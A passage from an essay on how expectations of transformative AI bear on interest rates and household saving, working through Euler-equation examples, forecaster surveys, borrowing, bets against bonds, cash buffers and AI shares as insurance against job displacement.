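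Most of this rise probably has little to do with expected abundance or extinction. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term American yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and the rest mainly to inflation and government deficits (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). A fifth of the 1.3-point rise since 2022 would be less than 0.3 points, while even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 0.5 points in the table above.

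Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes even less of the rise in yields to AI. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, but Brooks finds that government borrowing is much more unusual by historical standards. In early November, AI shares fell sharply on worries about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks's *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* treats this as a natural experiment. Three weeks earlier, however, an AI scare had raised fears about growth, and the 10-year yield had dropped by 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two bad inflation reports (Yardeni 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Neither episode is strong evidence, because too much else happens in any one week.

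The formula gives a real yield of 2.9% for people with γ = 2 who expect their spending to grow by about 1.5% a year, which is an ordinary rate of growth.

### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

A better test looks at many pieces of AI news together. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to bring fast growth or extinction, an impressive release should raise long-term yields.

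Yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks afterward. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To check whether chance could explain this fall, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. Over the 15 trading days on either side, random dates rarely produced a fall as large as the one around releases (p = 0.04 after correcting for the many bonds they tested). With 30 days on either side, the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

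They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 "faster" releases, and this result held over both windows. Its direction also stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases or controlled for other economic news. I would still treat it with some caution, since 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025 and their windows overlap.

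In the simplest model, in which one typical person stands for everybody, a fall in yields means that investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world with no scarcity. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ.

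Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 percentage points less growth, most of a rich country's normal growth, or 2.93 percentage points less yearly risk. For the risk to fall that much, investors must have started out believing it was at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% per decade. Neither drop seems a likely response to good news about AI. A change in the risk of extreme outcomes also can't be the full explanation, because those outcomes would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally useless. Yet long-term ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors came to expect less inflation.

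Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

- AI may enrich wealthy households, who save more of what they gain. Their extra savings then push rates down, even if everybody expects to be richer.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this.
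- AI may make the people who buy bonds poorer while it makes the economy richer.

The investment firm PIMCO points to precautionary saving and better public finances. It estimates that about half of the fall came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up their money for a long time. Uncertainty plays very little role in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, so they and PIMCO disagree about precautionary saving.

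The economist Tyler Cowen had earlier predicted that AI would raise real rates because companies would want to borrow heavily to invest and capital would become more productive. These effects may still explain part of the rise since 2022, but they can't explain why yields fell when the models came out.

### A model in which AI lowers interest rates

In Caleb Maresca's earlier model, which included a race for AI wealth, interest rates rose above 10%. In his 2026 paper, letting people differ in what they own produces the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

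In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who can save only in safe assets expect their wages to fall, so they save more. Their demand for safe assets pushes down the interest rate on those assets.

Under the formula, the two kinds of model imply very different interest rates. If everyone shared equally in 11% growth, the interest rate with γ = 2 would be about 23%. But the safe rate depends on how much buyers of safe assets expect their own spending to grow. If they are patient and expect no growth in their spending, the rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

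This works only if shareholders don't borrow all of the workers' savings. Chow and colleagues anticipated the point in 2023 but thought it weak. They argued that asset prices depend more on people with more money, so rates would rise even if only a small elite expected to become extremely rich and wanted to spend early. Maresca's result shows only that rates might not rise in that case. Shareholders whose wealth is very risky may want safe assets too.

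A low interest rate is fairly good evidence that few investors expect AI to make everyone rich soon, but much weaker evidence against displacement. Someone who expects machines to take most people's wages may not disagree with bond investors.

### Which model fits you

For a saving decision, the growth of the economy matters less than the growth of your own spending. You can put your own spending growth and your estimate of the extinction risk into the formula to get a personal break-even rate. You should save less than you do now if that rate is higher than the return you can safely earn, and more if it is lower.

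The examples below use γ = 2 and no impatience, and compare the result with the current real yield of 2.9%. They leave out uncertainty, which would lower every break-even rate.

| What you expect if you keep saving as you do now | Break-even rate | Compared with 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows by 1.5% a year | 3% | Change nothing |
| Spending grows tenfold in twenty years | About 26% | Save less |
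| Spending falls by 2% a year | −4% | Save more |
| 50% risk of extinction within ten years, otherwise 1.5% growth | About 10% | Save less |
| 50% risk of extinction within ten years, otherwise a fall of 2% a year | About 3% | Change nothing |

The model with one typical person suits someone whose income will rise with the economy, such as someone with a large share portfolio or a dependable claim on public payments. Maresca's 2026 model suits a worker who lives on wages and keeps any savings in the bank. Many people are in between, with a salary that AI threatens and a pension fund invested in shares.

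### Borrowing to spend now

Chow and colleagues suggest two things people can do if they think investors are badly underestimating AI. The first is to borrow. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, expect the same income as now if it isn't, and can borrow at 0%. If you borrow $10, you will repay it only if you survive, so you will repay $5 on average. The loan is attractive at any interest rate below 100%. Chow and colleagues point out that people could give the borrowed money away, for instance to AI safety work, instead of spending it on themselves.

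Even a cheap loan may be worth taking only in a limited amount. With γ = 2, the person in this example should borrow about $17 for every $100 they earn, because they would have to repay a larger loan out of income they may well live to need.

Households also can't borrow at the government's rate. If a bank charges 8% above inflation, someone with a break-even rate of 5% should spend from savings that earn 2.9% but shouldn't take out the loan. Only people with extreme forecasts have break-even rates above the rate on a typical unsecured loan.

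For those who do borrow, the danger is being wrong. Suppose the person in the running example borrows 20 and has to repay 30:

| | Spending now | Later, in ordinary growth | Later, in shared abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 30.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | About 1,150 |
| Saves nothing | 100 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Borrows 20 | 120 | 10 | 970 |

If abundance comes, the loan makes life slightly better now at no real cost. If it doesn't, the person has to live on 10. The possible loss is about 45 times the gain, so they should prefer this loan to saving nothing only if they are about 98% sure of abundance. The same threshold applies if they expect extinction instead. They need to be only about 90% sure to choose saving nothing.

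Being right too early can hurt almost as much. Someone who borrows $50,000 for ten years at 5% must repay about $6,500 a year. If everyone becomes rich in year twelve, this person will have repaid the whole loan from an ordinary salary. If they lose their job to AI in year six, they will owe four more years of payments with no salary.

### Betting that interest rates will rise

The second suggestion is to bet against long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere. An investor can profit by shorting a bond, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. Some funds do this for small investors.

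A correct bet that interest rates will rise can make a lot of money. As a rule of thumb, a bond's price falls by the rise in rates multiplied by the bond's duration, which is roughly the average wait for its payments. Chow and colleagues estimate that a 3-percentage-point rise would cut the value of a fund with a 20-year duration by 60%. The rule overstates large falls, so a bond with a single payment due in twenty years would lose about 44%.

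Someone who made this bet in January 2023 has probably made money. The rise in the 10-year real yield from 1.6% to 2.9% lowers the price of an inflation-adjusted payment due in ten years by about 12%, before interest and fees. But if deficits and inflation caused most of that rise, the profit had little to do with AI.

A more basic problem is that the winnings may arrive when they are of little or no use. Suppose the bet pays $10 for every dollar staked, but only once shared abundance has raised the winner's spending tenfold. With γ = 2, each dollar then does a hundredth as much good as before, so the $10 is worth 10 cents in today's terms. If humanity goes extinct, it is worth nothing. And if investors are right that transformative AI is not near, the person loses the stake in an ordinary future, where the money would have been useful.

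The bet therefore makes sense only if rates rise several years before transformative AI arrives, leaving time to spend the winnings. That would require a great many people to start saving less. A few well-informed investors can't raise rates by themselves. Even the very rich can't spend enough to change how much the whole world saves, and they have little reason to bet heavily on a payout they won't need. This also weakens the original argument from low rates. If the best-informed people aren't betting, rates may mostly reflect the plans of ordinary savers, many of whom have never thought about whether transformative AI is near.

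Chow and colleagues accept that investors might never get the chance to correct their mistake if AI killed everyone overnight. They think this is a poor reason to refuse to bet on rising rates unless you expect both a very sudden takeover and remarkably slow markets. That seems right for someone who expects AI to arrive gradually. But it doesn't help people who fear losing their jobs to AI, who would value the winnings most. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, safe rates fall as wages do, so a worker who had bet on rising rates would lose money on the bet just as they lost their job.

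Timing is a danger here as well. One fund that Chow and colleagues mention triples the bet against bonds, and bonds like the ones it bets against have a duration of about 18 years. If rates fell by one percentage point, the fund would lose more than half its value, and an investor who had borrowed to buy it might have to sell before rates recovered. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of new models. Each of those declines would have cost such a fund about 5%, so people betting on AI this way could lose money on good news about it.

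People who disagree with the market can act on their view without taking on new debt. They can save less, spend some of their savings, and keep the rest out of long-term bonds. Someone with a fixed-rate mortgage can also choose not to repay it early. The lender can't raise the rate or demand early repayment, and if interest rates jump, the borrower keeps a rate that is no longer available, though they still need an income to make the payments.

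## Turning beliefs into one saving rate

In the running example, the right amount to save ranges from nothing to 41.3, depending on which of the four outcomes occurs. Most people who think about transformative AI aren't certain which outcome will occur, and they have to choose an amount before they find out.

### The procedure

The Euler equation still works when the future is uncertain. Under the best plan, spending a dollar today does as much good as saving it does on average across the outcomes:

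u′(100 − s) = p₁R₁ × u′(y₁ + R₁s) + p₂R₂ × u′(y₂ + R₂s) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, y₁ is outside income in that outcome, and R₁ is what a saved dollar grows to. To use the equation:

1. Give each outcome a probability, so that they add up to 100%. The outcomes should describe the years in which you plan to spend the money.
2. Estimate your own outside income and return in each outcome.
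3. Pick a value of s and work out both sides. If the right-hand side is larger, save more, and if it is smaller, save less.
4. Repeat until the two sides match.

A saver's assumptions about outside income and the investment return should fit the same scenario. Allison Schrager's column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) connects the two through the public finances. If AI speeds up innovation, tax revenue grows and the government can more easily keep its pension promises. If AI falls short of expectations, share prices and tax revenue both fall. So a saver who assumes a stock market crash shouldn't also assume a generous state pension.

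The return under displacement is especially hard to estimate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a world in which an AI breakthrough may cause extinction or shrink ordinary households' share of total consumption. These households can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in all the private ones, so they can't fully protect themselves. Their savings may therefore grow more slowly than the wealth of people who own AI.

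### What forecasters can tell you

Nobody publishes reliable probabilities for these four outcomes, but two large studies from 2026 help. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models how three rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then.

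| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
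| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Yearly return to capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Even the extreme scenario doesn't fit neatly into one of the four outcomes. A software engineer might lose their job and have to accept lower pay, while an electrician earns a third more than without AI. Workers' total earnings are about the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. The average wage ends up 9.7% higher than without AI, or 9.2% lower if the economy is slow to add new equipment.

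The model stops at 2030 largely because it doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the electrician too. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule out any of them.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

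When economists were told to assume rapid AI progress, their median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when they weren't told which scenario to assume. AI experts expected 5.3% under rapid progress. Assuming rapid progress raised the economists' forecast for median household income in 2050 from about $93,000 to $100,000, after inflation. For a typical family, that is much closer to ordinary growth than to abundance or displacement.

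The main reason they gave is that economies absorb new technology slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and the economists thought shortages of chips, power and data centres could hold AI back too. But they were far from sure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their 80% range for 2050 under rapid progress was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force, which is now about 62%.

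So even if you believe that powerful AI is near, you still don't know which outcome to expect. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 and found that whether AI progress was rapid explained only about 5% of it. The economists also disagreed much more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about how likely that level was.

Some of that disagreement may come from how the scenarios were worded. Each one covered everything from research to household robots, so two economists who both imagined "rapid progress" may have pictured different technology. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small.

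The economists may also be too cautious. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by an average of about 7% a year between 2024 and 2030. When asked to assume rapid progress, the median economist in Karger's survey gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5%. AI has also advanced a lot since the survey closed in February 2026, so the probability of rapid progress by 2030 should now be higher than 14%. Some of that extra probability should still go to ordinary growth, because the technology could arrive by 2030 but change household budgets slowly.

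### The answer for one set of beliefs

Suppose the person in the running example gives ordinary growth a 40% chance, shared abundance 25%, displacement 20% and extinction 15%. They also expect savings to grow fivefold under displacement. The equation becomes:

1/(100 − s)² = 0.4 × 1.5/(40 + 1.5s)² + 0.25 × 5/(1,000 + 5s)² + 0.2 × 5/(10 + 5s)²

Extinction adds nothing to the right-hand side. If the person saves 20, another saved dollar does 32% more good than a spent one. If they save 30, it does 40% less good. The two sides are equal when s is about 23.3, which is 7 less than the person would save if they didn't consider AI.

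Nearly all of the benefit of saving comes from two of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Outside income | Return factor | Spending later | Share of the benefit from the last dollar saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 40% | 40 | 1.5 | 75 | 63% |
| Shared abundance | 25% | 1,000 | 5 | 1,117 | Under 1% |
| Displacement | 20% | 10 | 5 | 127 | 37% |
| Extinction | 15% | – | – | – | None |

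Extra money does almost no good for someone who already has 1,000 to spend, and none for someone who is dead. An optimist who expects abundance and a pessimist who expects extinction can therefore save almost the same amount. If this person moved the whole 25% probability from abundance to extinction, the best amount for them to save would fall by less than 0.1.

This result assumes that rich people will have little new to buy. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* reaches no firm conclusion about the Italy trip, partly because invested money might matter enormously after AGI, or not at all. If abundance brought ten times as many kinds of goods, as in Trammell's theory, the person should save 31 instead of 23.

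### How the answer changes

The best amount to save depends heavily on the high return under displacement. If savings grow by only 1.5 in that outcome, the best amount rises from 23.3 to 28.6. If the person also moves 15 points of probability from abundance to displacement, it rises to 33, which is more than they would save without any beliefs about AI.

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues suggest a return in between. If the return to capital rose from 6.5% to 8.3% and stayed there for twenty years, a saved dollar would grow to about 40% more than it otherwise would, raising the return factor from 1.5 to 2.1. The person should then save 27. Korinek and colleagues warn that a fuller model could produce a much higher return, so 2.1 may be too low.

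Curvature matters as well:

| Beliefs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of ordinary growth | 36.7 | 30.3 | 27.1 |
| The four outcomes, high return under displacement | 30.2 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| The four outcomes, ordinary return under displacement | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| The same, with 15 points moved from abundance to displacement | 34.9 | 33.0 | 33.2 |

With logarithmic utility, none of these beliefs about AI justifies saving more than usual. With greater risk aversion (γ = 4), a 20% chance of displacement justifies saving more if returns stay ordinary. So two people who agree on every probability can still change their saving in opposite directions because one fears poverty more.

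AI could also disappoint. Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November thought the next American recession would most likely start in 2029 or later, and that a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Suppose the person moves 10 points of probability from ordinary growth to a bust in which savings only keep their value and the pension shrinks to 32. Their best saving rises by just 0.5, to 23.8.

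Small errors in all these estimates do limited harm. If the best saving rate is 23.3% and the person saves 30.3%, they lose as much wellbeing as if they earned 1.8% less.

### A simpler rule

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how people could survive global catastrophes, has proposed a rule that uses only one probability. Under this rule, people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. The person above gives ordinary growth a 40% chance, so they would save 40% of 30.3, or about 12.

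The rule is easy to remember, but 12 is only about half of what the full calculation gives. Part of the gap arises because the rule cuts saving in proportion to the probability, which cuts too much for the same reason as with extinction risk. Even if savings were useless in every AI outcome, this person should save 16.5. The rest of the gap comes from displacement, where savings are quite useful.

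In this example, following the rule costs as much wellbeing as losing $64 of every $1,000 earned. Ignoring AI altogether costs $18.

Denkenberger offered the rule as a rough guide with exceptions. He thought people who expect AI to take their job soon should save more, although he suspected that being able to change careers quickly is worth more than the savings. He also thought saving more could make sense for workers whose employers add generously to their pension contributions. His early calculations gave a somewhat higher saving rate than the rule, but he thought young people would have time to adjust.

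The exception for jobs covers much of what the rule gets wrong. Matching is less clear-cut. If an employer doubled every dollar the person saved, their best contribution would fall from 23.3 to 20.7, which is still well above 12, because the employer would supply part of the saving.

### If AI comes sooner

So far, the person has had a full working period to save before AI arrives. Now suppose that abundance, displacement or extinction would arrive halfway through that period. The person earns 50 in the first ten years. If displacement comes, they lose the 50 they would have earned in the next ten and live on their savings and a public payment of 5 per decade. The probabilities and returns are the same as before, including the high return under displacement.

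The person should now save about 42% of their pay in the first decade, up from 23%, because they have fewer years to save and more years to pay for. If ten years pass and ordinary growth continues, they can cut their saving to about 26% for the second decade.

An earlier date for AI is a strong reason to save more for someone who might lose their wages, but a reason to save less for someone who expects only great wealth or disaster. If the person moves the 20% chance they gave to displacement over to ordinary growth, they should save 22% of their pay if AI is twenty years away, but only 17% during the first decade if it is ten years away.

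Because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models a separate path for each possible arrival year, plus one in which AI never arrives. The paper then works backwards to find the best saving in each year before arrival. A household can approximate the answer by finding the best saving rate for an early arrival and for a late one, then choosing a rate in between.

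### Saved money can still be spent

Saving too much is easier to correct than spending too much, because extra savings can be spent later, but someone who has overspent may no longer have a wage from which to rebuild their savings.

If the person saves 23% of their pay for ten years and then abundance arrives, they will have spent 38 in that decade instead of 50, which they may regret slightly. If they save nothing and displacement arrives, they will have only the public payment to live on. With γ = 2, the second mistake does more than fifty times as much harm as the first.

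This is a reason to be suspicious of a plan that works only if one forecast comes true, but not a reason to put off purchases that can't wait. The Euler equation already accounts for it, so the 23.3 doesn't need a further margin for it.

Savings keep this flexibility only if people can get at them. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes meeting an AI safety researcher whose colleagues all paid in as little as they could, because they doubted they would live to need it. A commenter replied that American retirement accounts are less locked up than they seem. Savers can withdraw money early without a penalty in several ways, and in an emergency they can take it out and pay the tax later. The accounts also protect savings from most creditors in a bankruptcy.

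### A young worker, a parent and someone about to retire

The same beliefs about AI can raise one person's saving and lower another's. The table changes only the person's circumstances and keeps the probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%:

| Person | Certain of ordinary growth | Four outcomes, high return under displacement | Four outcomes, ordinary return under displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-year-old | 1 | 17 | 24 |
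| Running example | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Parent with a mortgage | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| Near retirement | 30 | 21 | 22 |

For the 25-year-old, "later" means the second half of their career, when they would normally earn 120. Under ordinary growth they have almost no reason to save yet, because they will be richer later. Displacement would leave them with 10 instead of 120, so even a 20% chance of it is a reason to start now. A young person may not be able to save 17% of a starting salary, and learning skills that will hold their value might be a better use of the money, but expecting AI to change everything is a poor reason to save nothing.

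The parent pays 20 towards a mortgage in each period. If displacement leaves them with outside income of 10, they need to have saved about 7 at an ordinary return to keep the house, before buying any food. They could sell, but many of their neighbours might have lost their wages at the same time. Parents should also hold more of their savings in a form they can use at short notice, since they will still have to support their children if they lose their wages.

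Someone near retirement has few wages left to lose. In the table, their pension of 40 continues under displacement, so AI mainly gives them reasons to spend. The advice changes if the pension is at risk, or if most of their money is in shares that could crash just before they stop work. Transformative AI is also less likely to arrive before they need the money, so they should usually give the ordinary growth scenario a weight above 40%.

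### What two periods leave out

The example ignores existing savings, which most people have. These savings work like extra outside income that grows with the return. A person who starts with 20 in a fund should save 10 more instead of 23.

The example also treats twenty years of work as a single moment. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) uses a much more realistic model. People start work at 22, retire at 65 and live to 90 at most. Each year they might lose their job, change employers, get a raise or die. They choose how much to spend and choose among four investments, but they can't borrow. Finding the best plan requires tracking seven things about each person, including how long they have been in their job and their average pay so far.

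Three of the differences matter most for someone thinking about AI. First, pay usually rises with age, so a constant saving rate is too high for people in their twenties and too low for people in their fifties. Second, a household needs a cash buffer for ordinary layoffs in addition to the savings calculated here. Third, the example assumes one income for each outcome, but displacement could leave some people with half pay and others with nothing. If outside income under displacement is equally likely to be 0 or 20, rather than always 10, the best amount at the ordinary return rises from 28.6 to 29.3.

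A detailed model would give a better starting point than 30.3, but its user would still have to supply the probabilities. It makes sense for most households to start with the saving rate from an ordinary retirement plan and use the example to decide whether to raise or lower it, and by how much.

### When to do the calculation again

In the example, shifting ten percentage points of probability from one outcome to another changes the best amount to save by no more than about 3. So a new model release or a billionaire's prediction rarely justifies a new plan. News about your own income or return can matter more. For example, if a law guaranteed displaced workers 30 instead of 10, the best amount to save at the ordinary return would fall from 28.6 to 24.1.

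News that AI has become more capable is also weaker evidence about your finances than it seems, because AI's abilities explained little of the variation in the economists' forecasts. Korinek and colleagues suggest tracking four measurable things: how many tasks AI can do, how many firms use it, how much time it saves on each task, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The last is the most useful to a saver for judging displacement. A job search normally takes about three months, but in an August survey of 10,980 American adults by Korinek and colleagues, the median answer implied that a worker displaced by AI in 2030 would need about eight.

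So far these signs look ordinary. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on American jobs and productivity were still small, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of this work in June.

Small effects so far are only weak evidence for ordinary growth, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely differ before 2028. If unemployment among office and professional workers is still close to 3% at the end of the decade, a saver can move some probability from displacement to ordinary growth. If it passes 4.5% and keeps rising, they should move some from ordinary growth to displacement, preferably while they still have a salary.

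People who expect a higher risk of unemployment should spend less, whether they are rich or poor. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) presents a model in which people made one and a half times as pessimistic about losing their jobs plan to spend less at every level of wealth.

Slow changes are easier to miss than sudden ones. The asset manager BlackRock modelled households whose income changes over ten years because of AI. Those that didn't see the change coming had to cut spending more sharply or take more investment risk later in life, because their earlier choices no longer fitted their income. Redoing the calculation once a year, and whenever your job, pension rights or family changes, would catch most gradual shifts in income. If your raises have fallen behind inflation for two years in a row, that is better evidence of your own risk of displacement than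 a forecast.

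## Where to keep the savings

A dollar helps most in the outcomes where its owner has little else, so two portfolios with the same average return can differ greatly in how much they help their owner. In the worked example, nearly all the benefit of saving came from two of the four outcomes, ordinary growth and displacement, so savings need to do well in those two.

The calculations below compare how different holdings behave. They are not personal advice, which would depend on a saver's taxes, debts, family and country.

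### Cash for a job loss

Cash in an ordinary bank account pays the bills when wages stop suddenly. A household can estimate how much it needs:

cash needed = months without pay × (necessary spending − income that continues)

Suppose a household needs $3,500 a month and would receive $1,500 a month in unemployment benefits for up to six months. It would need $6,000 in savings to cover a normal three-month job search. Korinek and colleagues' survey implied an eight-month search for a worker displaced by AI, which would require $19,000 because the benefits would end after six months.

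A couple who both work as translators shouldn't count either salary as income that continues.

If cash earns two percentage points less than other savings, holding $19,000 of it costs $380 a year. Without that cash, the household might have to sell shares when prices are low. After a 40% fall, raising $19,000 would mean selling shares that had been worth about $31,700. This could easily happen, because recessions often bring layoffs and lower share prices together.

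AI models seem to give similar advice. *AI Financial Advice* asked a representative sample of people to write requests for financial advice, then simulated what would happen if they followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. In the simulation, people kept larger cash buffers, and more of them owned broad share funds.

A cash buffer can't replace wages that never return. Once benefits ended, $19,000 would last this household less than six months. Protection against losing work for good has to come from something that grows or that pays out when wages fall.

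### Shares as insurance against displacement

The average customer loses money on home insurance, but people buy it because it pays out when they badly need the money. Shares in AI companies could do the same for workers whose wages AI threatens.

Suppose the person in the running example has saved 30 and sees an 80% chance of ordinary growth, with outside income of 40, and a 20% chance of displacement, with outside income of 10. They can choose among three funds:

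| Fund | Return factor in ordinary growth | Return factor in displacement | Average | Good done by the first dollar moved there from the safe fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe fund | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | – |
| AI companies | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 10% more |
| Companies that AI would hurt | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 10% less |

The AI fund has the lowest average return, but the first dollar moved there does the most good. With everything in the safe fund, the person would spend 85 later in ordinary growth and 55 in displacement. With γ = 2, an extra dollar therefore does (85/55)² ≈ 2.4 times as much good in displacement as in ordinary growth. Displacement is unlikely, but the AI fund pays 0.9 more than the safe fund if it happens, and only 0.3 less in ordinary growth.

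The best plan is to move about 16 of the 30 into the AI fund. The person would then spend 80 in the ordinary growth case and 69 in the displacement case.

*Hedging the Singularity* applies this idea to the whole stock market. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest. The main idea comes from a 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, who showed that investors may accept lower returns on growth stocks because those stocks protect them from being displaced by innovation.

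In Chen's main example, a sudden AI breakthrough makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With the γ of 4 used in the paper, an extra dollar then does about 3.2 times as much good. The breakthrough also multiplies the dividends of listed AI companies by 3.2, compared with 1.2 for other companies. Investors therefore bid up AI shares before anything has happened:

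| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The higher price of AI shares is the cost of the insurance they provide. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is 1%, AI shares in the model return about 5.8% in each year without one, while other shares return 9.7%. That is a fair price for someone with an average risk of displacement, a better deal for a translator who is more exposed than the typical investor, and a worse one for a retired person with a secure pension.

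### What AI shares may not cover

Listed companies may receive only part of the gains from AI. Founders and early investors own much of the private AI companies, and some future winners don't exist yet. If households in Chen's model could also buy shares in these companies, most of the extra value of listed AI shares would disappear.

The AI fund could be a bad buy as insurance if private firms take more of the profits. In the running example, the fund has to pay at least 2.0 in the displacement scenario to be worth holding. If it paid only 1.6, the first dollar moved there would do 10% less good than in the safe fund.

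Extinction risk also makes AI shares less useful as insurance, because some of the breakthroughs that would make them valuable would also kill their owners. If a fifth of breakthroughs caused extinction, the price of AI shares in the last row of the table would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 years of dividends.

The finances of people who work for AI companies already depend on AI. An engineer with company stock could lose both salary and savings if the industry shrank. If AI replaced the engineer instead, the stock would probably provide some insurance. Buying an AI fund as well would increase the engineer's losses if the industry shrank, and the engineer may not need the extra insurance.

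Most other workers can afford only a little of this insurance. Someone who earns $60,000 and owns $10,000 of AI shares would need them to rise twelvefold to replace two years' pay.

### If the boom reverses

AI shares could crash even if the technology works. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models investors who expect AI equipment to earn an extra return that it never pays. Their optimism raises share prices, which encourages companies to build more data centres. As disappointing results arrive, the optimism fades:

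x = x₀ / (1 + h × t)

Here x₀ is the extra yearly return that investors expect at the start, t is the number of years since then, and h is how quickly they learn. Their optimism halves in five years if h = 0.2 and in two years if h = 0.5.

The outcome depends on how much companies build before the optimism fades. If they build enough, the economy keeps its larger stock of equipment. The equipment's owners are richer and save more of their income, which lowers interest rates and makes the equipment worth maintaining. If investors lose faith too soon, prices crash and the economy slowly returns to where it started.

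Shareholders can lose whether the boom succeeds or fails. Suppose they pay $150 for equipment that would normally sell for $100. If the boom succeeds, the price still drifts back towards $100, even though the data centres keep running. If it fails, the price drops below $100 for a time, because the economy has more equipment than is worth replacing. Caballero's figures are illustrations, so savers can't use them to predict the size or timing of a crash.

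Workers do much better in this model than in Chen's. Their wages rise if the boom succeeds and never fall below the starting level if it fails, because companies add enough ordinary equipment to keep up with the AI workers. Epoch AI doubts that companies will do this. If Caballero is right about wages, AI shares aren't insurance for workers, because there is no fall in wages to insure against.

Even a small chance of a crash greatly reduces how much the person in the running example should hold in the AI fund. Suppose they move 10 percentage points of probability from ordinary growth to a crash in which the AI fund pays only 0.5 and their outside income is 32. The best holding drops from 16 to under 6 of the 30 they have saved. Some AI exposure is still worth having, but a forecast of displacement doesn't justify putting everything into AI.

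Investors might also demand a higher return for taking such risks. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that AI raises the extra return on shares over safe assets by about 3 percentage points. This estimate is for shares in general, so it is consistent with Chen's result that AI shares should return less than other shares.

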